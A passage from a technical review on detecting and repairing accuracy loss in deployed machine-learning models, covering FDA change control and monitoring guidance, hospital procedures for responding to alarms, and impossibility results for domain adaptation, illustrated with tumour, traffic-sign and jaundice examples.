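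*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a second review from an overlapping team, covers 94 sources on systems in live use. Tools can do much of the observing and alerting, but people still do a large part of the investigation and response. Of the 78 sources that present a monitoring method or tool, 45 report no formal evaluation, 24 report tests offline or under controlled conditions, and only nine report an evaluation in live production. A hospital choosing a monitoring tool will therefore find little evidence that it works in practice, though these counts of publications don't show what share of organisations can measure accuracy.

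None of the 94 sources covers a whole system, from preparing the data to the decisions people make with the output. This matters in a hospital because the cause of an error may lie outside the model. If new scanner software sharpens every image, a monitor that records only the model's predictions may raise an alarm without identifying the cause.

To recognise a decline, a hospital also needs to know how accurate the model was at the start, but for many devices the published evidence is thin. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, examined the AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared or approved by December 2025. Only 34 had links to registered prospective trials, which follow patients forward in time, and only three had evaluations of outcomes such as death or readmission. According to the Congressional Research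 Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, most AI devices reached the market through a route that requires them to be "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. A hospital should therefore measure a device's accuracy on its own labelled scans before relying on it.

### Why a repaired device may need a new review

Once engineers change a network's weights, the test results from the original review are for a different model. The repair may have introduced negative flips, and in medicine these could affect the rarest kinds of patients. Guan and colleagues warn that a model updated with new data can lose what it had learned about rare conditions or particular groups. It may then misdiagnose future patients who resemble the older cases.

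In the United States, a manufacturer that wants to change a device significantly may have to submit it to the FDA again. A predetermined change control plan avoids this for changes that the manufacturer can foresee. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2024) explains that the FDA authorises the planned changes as part of the original marketing application, so the manufacturer can make them later without a new one. According to Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, a plan should describe the changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop, validate and introduce them, and assess their impact. For a network that finds tumours, a manufacturer might write:

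- Change: continue training the network on scans from new scanner models.
- Method: collect 300 confirmed tumours from each new model, and split the data by patient. Release the new version only if it finds more of the tumours on the new scanner and breaks no more than 1% of the correct answers on the old ones.
- Impact: estimate the harm from missed tumours and false alarms, and explain how the tests limit it.

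Such a plan suits ordinary retraining better than DeepRepair, which is meant for damage that nobody has identified. The manufacturer could instead describe the repair procedure and the tests that every repaired version must pass, without naming the damage. But the FDA would have to accept that the procedure works on damage nobody has seen, and the published experiments give little support for that. Test-time adaptation is even harder to fit into a plan, because there is no fixed version to test. The manufacturer would have to validate the rule for updating the weights and limit how much they can change.

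*Final FDA guidance on PCCP includes clarification on version control* (Al-Faruque, 2024) reports that the FDA added a section on tracking versions. Two hospitals may use different versions of a device with the same name, so an accuracy figure from one hospital may not apply to the other.

### Which FDA documents are final

The guidance on change control plans is final, but the guidance on monitoring is not:

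| FDA document | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Change control plans for AI devices | December 2024; current version August 2025 | Final |
| Lifecycle management of AI devices | January 2025 | Draft |
| Request for comment on performance in the real world | September 2025 | Neither draft nor final guidance |
| Discussion paper on generative AI devices | August 2026 | For discussion |

The FDA issued draft guidance on these plans in April 2023 and the first final version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in 2024. Even final guidance is not law, and the law firm Knobbe Martens quotes the FDA's statement that its guidance documents "do not establish legally enforceable responsibilities".

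The January 2025 draft covers a device's whole life, including its time in use. Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care* describes a growing expectation that developers will monitor performance after sale to identify problems such as drift. For fiscal 2026, the FDA put the draft on a second-tier list of documents to finalise if resources allowed. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finalising it is now a top priority for fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026.

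The FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) lists changes in clinical practice, patients, data and infrastructure as possible causes of declining performance. The agency also concedes that the usual tests, on past data or fixed benchmarks, "are not designed to predict behavior in dynamic, real-world environments". It asks basic questions, such as what should trigger a closer evaluation and how organisations define and respond to a decline. The American Hospital Association replied that the FDA should concentrate on higher-risk devices. According to the trade magazine 24x7, the association also asked for help with the cost and infrastructure of monitoring, particularly for rural hospitals and those serving poorer patients.

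Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty about a generative AI device before sale and rely more on monitoring afterwards. This would be risky while so few monitoring methods have been evaluated in live use. The FDA is still developing tools to detect changes in a device's inputs and find the causes of poor performance, according to its *Methods and Tools for Effective Postmarket Monitoring*.

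### ECRI's monitoring project

On 3 December 2026, ECRI (2026), a US nonprofit that promotes safe healthcare, announced an FDA contract to monitor how AI devices perform in real use. Its chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, had described the work at a conference on 18 November. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that Schabacker was looking for hospitals to help build the system but gave no timetable, contract value or names of participating hospitals. A Taiwanese news report, 康's *FDA 授權 AI 醫材突破 1,600 款 攜手 ECRI 建立醫院監控系統追蹤實測成效* (2026), adds that the hospitals will supply 12 months of data. ECRI will also test some devices in its laboratory, and a public website will display the results.

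Combining data from many hospitals can reveal a decline much sooner. If ten hospitals each see ten tumours a week and the network declines at all of them, they will collect the necessary 193 tumours in about two weeks, instead of the 19 weeks one hospital would need. But if the network declines at only one of the ten, after a scanner update, the combined share of tumours found falls only from 93% to 92.5%. Detecting that takes about 16,500 tumours, or more than three years. ECRI will therefore need to analyse the results by hospital, scanner and software version as well. Twelve months may also be too short to reveal a slow decline, since the Maryland models remained effective for over a year.

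ECRI has also extended its network for reporting medical device problems to cover AI. It asks clinicians to report any incident in which an AI tool may have contributed to an error, and Schabacker said that reports had begun to arrive. Reports can reveal an obvious fault quickly, but they are less useful for silent degradation, because a doctor can't report a missed tumour that nobody knows about.

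### Responding to an alarm

Suppose the tumour network flags about 30 of 500 scans in an ordinary week, but only 15 in the week after a scanner's software update. Chance alone rarely produces such a large fall. Naveed and colleagues' 2026 review lists possible corrections, including fixing the data, changing settings, restricting what the system does, and retraining the model or rolling it back to an earlier version. The hospital could put them in this order:

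1. Check the alarm. A radiologist rereads that week's scans without seeing the network's answers, which shows whether the network has missed tumours or the week simply had fewer. There is experimental evidence for label-free alarms, though much of it comes from benchmarks and simulations, and good statistical grounds for checking them with labels.

2. Stop relying on the network for scans from the updated scanner. Radiologists read these scans without its help, and the hospital checks the patients it may have missed. This step rests on accepted practice. Schabacker advises hospitals to settle "Who has the authority?" before they introduce a device. Health Data Management names three decisions to assign: overriding the device at once, suspending it across a unit, and bringing it back. Merely asking a doctor to glance at each answer is a weak safeguard unless the hospital measures how often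 doctors catch the errors.

3. Find the cause. If the hospital has kept the raw data from older scans with known diagnoses, it can process them with the new software and count how many of the network's answers change. This requires no new labels. The evidence for reproducing a suspected fault in this way comes from simulated faults in tabular data, so its use on scanners is a reasonable extension.

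4. Repair whatever caused the decline. If the update changed a sharpening setting, the hospital can change it back and leave the network alone, which avoids both negative flips and a new review. If the new images are here to stay, the manufacturer may have to repair the network, under its change control plan if that covers the case. Most of the evidence for repair methods comes from small benchmark images, so success on hospital scans is far from certain.

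5. Run the repaired network beside the old one on the same scans, without using the new answers in treatment. Suppose 2,000 scans contain 40 tumours, and the repaired network finds six that the old one missed but misses two that the old one found. Chance typically produces a difference of about √8, or 2.8, so a gain of four is weak evidence and the trial should continue. The comparison rests on standard statistics. Keeping the new answers out of treatment is accepted practice.

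6. Keep the old version ready, and decide in advance which results will bring it back. Rollback is accepted practice from software engineering, and it undoes the harm from a bad repair. It doesn't undo the shift. If the scanner still produces the new kind of image, the old network will miss the same tumours as before, and the radiologists will have to go on reading those scans without it.

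## What no repair can recover

Some errors would remain after any repair, because the data available for the repair don't determine the right answer. A hospital that has rolled back to its old network in the hope of a better repair later would still face these errors.

### Two worlds with the same photographs

Suppose a city marks its bus lanes with a blue sign, and a driverless taxi's classifier labels the sign "keep out". In world A, taxis remain banned from the lanes. In world B, the city opens the lanes to taxis but keeps the sign, so the correct label becomes "may enter". The taxi's camera records the same photographs in both worlds.

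A repair that uses only these photographs and the old training data receives the same input in both worlds, so it produces the same network. If that network answers "keep out" for a fraction p of the signs, its accuracy on them is p in world A and 1 − p in world B, so at least one of the two is 50% or lower. More photographs or a better algorithm would not change this limit.

The argument assumes that the method has no labels from deployment and that both worlds are possible. An engineer may reasonably reject the second assumption because cities seldom change what a sign means, but that knowledge doesn't come from the photographs. A new rule may also leave visible traces, such as taxis in the bus lane, but then the inputs from the two worlds are no longer identical.

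The same problem affects the decision whether to adapt at all. Jhawar and Wang (2026), in *When is Test-Time Adaptation Identifiable From Unlabeled Evidence?*, construct two worlds with the same mix of unlabelled inputs and these error rates:

| | Keep the source model | Adapt it |
|---|---|---|
| World A | 56.25% | 25.00% |
| World B | 21.00% | 52.75% |

Any rule based only on the unlabelled inputs must choose in the same way in both worlds. If the worlds are equally likely, always keeping the source model gives an average error of 38.6%, and always adapting it gives 38.9%. Someone who knew which world it was could reduce the average error to 23.0%.

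Sometimes the stream of images contains the missing information, but the selection rule ignores it. Jhawar and Wang built pairs of CIFAR-100-C streams with the same images in a different order. In 157 of 270 pairs, the best of five options (four adaptation methods and no adaptation) differed between the two streams, so a rule that ignores order can't choose correctly for both. On DomainNet-126, a rule using 11 statistics about how the source model's outputs change along the stream chose the best option in 93.3% of cases, compared with 45.6% for a rule that ignored order. Information about order gave no such advantage on CIFAR-100-C streams with randomly varied conditions. Concept shift, by contrast, may leave no trace in the images or their order.

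*Continual Visual Learning under Evolving Semantic Concept Shift* (2026) proves that unlabelled images can't reveal which labelling rule is in force, then supplies the missing information to its method as a revised specification and a few labelled examples. For the bus lane, a notice from the city would be enough. Unlabelled data can still help once some labels exist. In simulations of concept shift, *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (2026) found that a test using both labelled and unlabelled data performed best.

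### What the impossibility theorems assume

One might expect covariate shift to be safe, since the correct label for each image stays the same. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, show that this isn't enough. They consider two classes and a learner that receives labelled training inputs and unlabelled inputs from use. Its goal is to do nearly as well in use as the best classifier in a fixed family. They examine covariate shift and two further assumptions:

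- **Similar inputs:** the two input distributions give similar probabilities to every region on which two classifiers in the family disagree.
- **A shared classifier:** some classifier in the family has a low error on both distributions.

Covariate shift combined with only one of the other two assumptions is not enough. For any learner and any sample sizes, some labelling satisfies both assumptions but gives the learner an error of at least 50% with a probability of at least one half. The theorem for similar inputs requires the family of classifiers to be simple compared with the number of possible inputs. The theorem for a shared classifier requires the family to include at least three classifiers whose positive regions are nested on some set of inputs, as with a sliding threshold. Similar inputs and a shared classifier are sufficient together, with or without covariate shift.

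The covariate shift assumption helps so little because it only restricts the labels of inputs that occur in both training and use. Suppose the training inputs are the odd numbers from 1 to 11 and the inputs in use are the even numbers from 0 to 10. The two sets cover almost the same range but share no number, so the even numbers can have any labels without violating the assumption. The same problem arises with photographs, because a camera almost never records exactly the same pixels twice.

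Even the textbook remedy of reweighting the training data can therefore do harm. Suppose each image is a number between 0 and 1, spread evenly in training. Numbers from 0.85 to 0.95 are stop signs and all others are speed limit signs. The classifier answers "speed limit" below a threshold and "stop sign" above it. Ordinary training puts the threshold at 0.85, with a 5% error. In use, only numbers above 0.95 occur, so reweighting counts only those and moves the threshold to 1:

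| Correct label above 0.95 in use | Error without reweighting | Error with reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| Speed limit, as in training | 100% | 0% |
| Stop sign | 0% | 100% |

The learner has the same data in both cases. The second case is concept shift, but Ben-David and colleagues also use the odd and even numbers to construct a pair of cases in which covariate shift holds both times.

These worst cases don't show that a repair will fail on real fog. Adaptation often works on the corruption benchmarks because adding a little fog to an image of a stop sign doesn't change its correct label. Ben-David (2012), in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation*, states this kind of assumption formally as the condition that boundaries between classes run through regions with few inputs. If this condition holds under covariate shift, and training covers every region that occurs in use, then giving each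 new input the label of its nearest training example has a guaranteed error limit. But one term of that limit shrinks only as m^(−1/(d+1)), where m is the number of training examples and d the number of values per input. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so halving this term would take 2³⁰⁷³ times as many examples, which makes the guarantee useless for images.

### The same images, two different accuracies

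Estimating accuracy without labels has the same limit. Garg and colleagues assume full knowledge of the labelled training distribution and the unlabelled deployment distribution, which is more than any finite sample could provide. They prove that even then, the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier can be determined only if assumptions about the shift leave a single possible relation between input and label. Assuming label shift is enough, and so is assuming covariate shift if every deployment input could also occur in training, but knowing only that the shift is one of the two is not enough.

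Suppose a simple classifier answers "stop sign" whenever it sees a large red area. In training, half the signs are stop signs. It sees red on 80% of them and on 10% of the speed limit signs, so red appears in 45% of images and the error is 15%. In use, red appears in only 17%:

| Explanation | Stop signs among red images | Error in use |
|---|---|---|
| Label shift: only 10% of signs are now stop signs | 47% | 11% |
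| Covariate shift: red images are rarer but mean the same | 89% | 17% |

The same unlabelled images are consistent with both an improvement and a decline. Garg and colleagues give a similar example with two bell curves, in which the two explanations imply different errors for every classifier. In the stop-sign example, a few labels would help a great deal. Of ten labelled red images, about five would be stop signs under label shift and about nine under covariate shift.

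Labels collected during deployment can also improve the repair. *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains* (Ben-David et al., 2010) shows how to weight errors on the new labelled data against errors on the old, based on the size of each sample and how much their distributions differ.

### Information that the damage destroys

If heavy blur makes a sign for 30 and a sign for 80 look identical, a classifier has to give both the same answer. The highest possible accuracy comes from choosing, for each blurred image, the label that is most often correct. Suppose 1,000 blurred photographs contain 600 signs for 30 and 400 for 80, and the first digit always looks one of three ways:

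| Appearance of the first digit | Signs for 30 | Signs for 80 | Best answer | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open on the left | 300 | 20 | 30 | 300 |
| Unclear | 240 | 180 | 30 | 240 |
| Closed | 60 | 200 | 80 | 200 |
| Total | 600 | 400 | | 740 |

No classifier can exceed 74% on these images, even with perfect labels and unlimited training. Restoring them first doesn't raise this limit, because the restoration program has only the blurred image to work from, and restoration may lower accuracy. Suppose a diffusion model restores each unclear digit as a sharp 3 or a sharp 8, in proportion to how likely each is. It will draw a 3 in 4/7 of cases, whatever the real digit is, and be right (4/7)² + (3/7)² = 51% of the time. Always answering "30" for the same unclear images is right 57% of the time. Because the restored picture looks clear, it may hide that the digit was a guess.

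A repair can also destroy information. In *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019) describe an extreme case, a network that gives every image the same features. Foggy and clear images then match perfectly, but the features contain no information about the sign. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) makes the general point that the label must remain predictable from the features, and that the error caused by losing information in them can't be observed without labels.

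Low accuracy alone doesn't prove that the images have lost the information needed to classify them, since DeepRepair corrected more than half of AllConvNet's residual failures under Gaussian noise. Engineers usually don't know how much accuracy a repair can recover, so they should try one before concluding that the images are useless.

Raising the best possible accuracy requires more information about the sign. In this example, a second photograph raises it from 74% to 82.6% if the blur varies independently between the two. If the lens is permanently out of focus, a second photograph adds little, and the car needs a new lens, another sensor or a map of speed limits. The classifier can also abstain when the digit is unclear. It would then classify 580 of the 1,000 images and get 500 of them (86%) right, and the car could keep to the lower limit for the rest.

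### Style that carries the label

Style transfer assumes that an image's style carries no information about its label. Park and colleagues base test-time style shifting on the premise that feature statistics in the early layers cluster by domain, regardless of class. This assumption is reasonable for drawings and photographs of dogs, but in medical images colour and texture can be signs of disease.

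Suppose a classifier detects jaundice, which turns the skin yellow. One of its channels responds to yellow and averages 4 for healthy patients and 10 for patients with jaundice. The classifier's threshold is 7. A new camera adds 3 to every value. If a program adjusts each photograph so that its average matches that of the training images, all patients end up with the same value, because the adjustment removes the symptom along with the camera's tint.

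DeepRepair could cause the opposite error. If the old network missed jaundice in a patient's photograph, that photograph becomes a style reference. Applying its style to a photograph of a healthy patient produces an image of yellow skin labeled "healthy". Both the label and the consistency term then train the network to ignore yellow skin. As published, DeepRepair can't avoid creating such images, because it doesn't use the labels of the failures.

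The objection doesn't apply to every medical use of style transfer. Restyling the Camelyon17 tissue slides raised accuracy, which suggests that much of their difference in colour came from the laboratories. A doctor can often say beforehand which colours matter. Engineers can then restrict style transfer to images with the same diagnosis, if they have labels, or to the background. Better still, they can photograph a colour card with the new camera, find that the camera adds 3, and subtract 3 from each patient's value, which returns the healthy patients to 4 and the sick patients to 10.

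Without a colour card, they might estimate the camera's effect from the average over many patients. Suppose 10% of patients in the training data had jaundice, giving an average of 4.6, and the new camera is in a liver clinic where 80% have it, giving an average of 11.8. The program subtracts the full difference of 7.2, although only 3 of it comes from the camera and the rest comes from the change in patients. Readings for patients with jaundice drop from 13 to 5.8, below the threshold, and the classifier misses all of them.

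### Matching images when the classes have changed

The same mistake can affect any method that makes deployment images resemble the training images as a group. Domain-adversarial training, for example, adjusts a network until a second classifier can't tell from the features whether an image comes from training or deployment. *Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment* (Wu, Kaushik and colleagues, 2019) proves that if the features match exactly as a group and the network makes no errors on the training distribution, its error in deployment is at least the difference in class shares between training and deployment.

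Suppose half the training images are stop signs and half are speed limit signs, but in use the mix is 10% and 90%. Because the features have the same distribution in both places, the network must answer "stop sign" for half the images in use. Out of 1,000 images, the best case is:

| | Network answers "stop sign" | Network answers "speed limit" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop signs | 100 | 0 | 100 |
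| Speed limit signs | 400 | 500 | 900 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

The error is at least 40%, even if the source model would have read every sign correctly. *Adversarial Unsupervised Domain Adaptation with Conditional and Label Shift* (2021) describes this as label shift turning into concept shift inside the network, since the same features now have different correct labels in training and in use. *SENTRY* (2020) reports supporting evidence from a network trained on photographs of house numbers and adapted to a set of handwritten digits in which some digits were much more common than others. Adversarial matching did particularly badly on the most common digits.

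Matching the inputs from training and use can cause errors even when the class shares are equal. Zhao and colleagues construct an example with two equally common classes in both training and use, where some classifier makes no errors on either set of inputs. A transformation then makes the two sets match perfectly but maps each class in use onto the opposite class in training. The error rates of any classifier on the transformed inputs add up to 100% across training and use, so reducing the training error raises the error in use.

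Matching only the average can also be harmful. Suppose speed limit signs have an average score of 2 and stop signs −2, both with a standard deviation of 1, and the classifier's threshold is 0. In use, the overall average rises from 0 to 1.6, and the program moves the threshold to 1.6:

| Reason for the rise | Error with the threshold at 0 | Error with the threshold at 1.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Every score rose by 1.6; the classes are still equal | 17.2% | 2.3% |
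| 90% of the signs are now speed limit signs | 2.3% | 31.0% |

In the second case the best threshold is about −0.55, so the program moves it in the wrong direction. Jhawar and Wang prove that this happens whenever the classes were equally common at first and only their shares have changed. The average can't distinguish the two cases, but here the full set of scores can, because it has two equal peaks in the first case and two very unequal ones in the second.

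Wu and colleagues propose a looser match, which requires only that no features be more than 1 + β times as common in use as in training. For the change from 50:50 to 90:10, β = 0.8 is enough to allow an error-free network, because speed limit signs become 1.8 times as common. *Adversarial Support Alignment* (2022) goes further and matches only the range of features that occur, regardless of their frequency. Both methods make a correct match possible, but neither guarantees it, since the match could still swap the classes. A small random sample of labelled images from use would show the new class shares and whether the classes have been swapped.

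### Failures that nobody has collected

A repair learned from failures depends on which failures engineers have collected. If one kind makes up a share p of all failures, a random collection of n failures has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of containing none of that kind. With 1,000 failures, as in DeepRepair's experiments, a kind that makes up 0.1% of failures is missing 37% of the time, and one that makes up 0.01% is missing 90% of the time. Real collections are also not random. A collection made in summer contains no failures caused by snow, and no collection includes errors that nobody noticed.

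Ben-David's lectures give a bound that shows what a missing kind means. Let C be the smallest ratio, over all inputs, between an input's frequency in the collected data and its frequency in use. If the correct labels don't change, then

error in use ≤ error on the collected distribution / C

Suppose the repaired network has a 1% error rate on the collected distribution, and foggy images are four times as common in use as in the collection. If no other kind of image is more underrepresented in the collection, C is 0.25 and the error rate in use is at most 4%. If snowy images occur in use but not in the collection, C is zero and there is no bound. The network may still read snowy signs correctly, but the collected data can't guarantee it.

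DeepRepair's success on corruptions it had not been repaired for is the best evidence against a pessimistic view of repair. But all 15 corruptions were applied to the same small images, so this is weak evidence that repair would work on a new type of sign or an unfamiliar disease.

The closest evidence on new subgroups concerns accuracy estimates rather than repairs. Garg and colleagues tested an accuracy estimator called average thresholded confidence (ATC). Its estimates were off by only about 4 to 10 points on shifted images of familiar subgroups, and were poorest for new subgroups. They also tuned another estimator, based on the fall in average confidence, using labelled, shifted images of familiar subgroups. On new subgroups of living things, tuning reduced this estimator's error from 24.4 to 13.3 points, but ATC was off by only 10.2 points without such tuning. Tuning on past shifts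 helped, but it did not make up for the missing subgroups.

Engineers can broaden the collection by labelling random images from use as well as reported failures, and by collecting in every season and region. If they know how a future shift will look, they can simulate it, for example by adding snow to summer photographs. For unforeseen kinds of failure, the car can slow down or hand control to a person when an image looks unlike anything in the collection. That precaution doesn't cover the bus lane sign, which looks the same after the rule changes, so somebody has to tell the engineers about the new rule.
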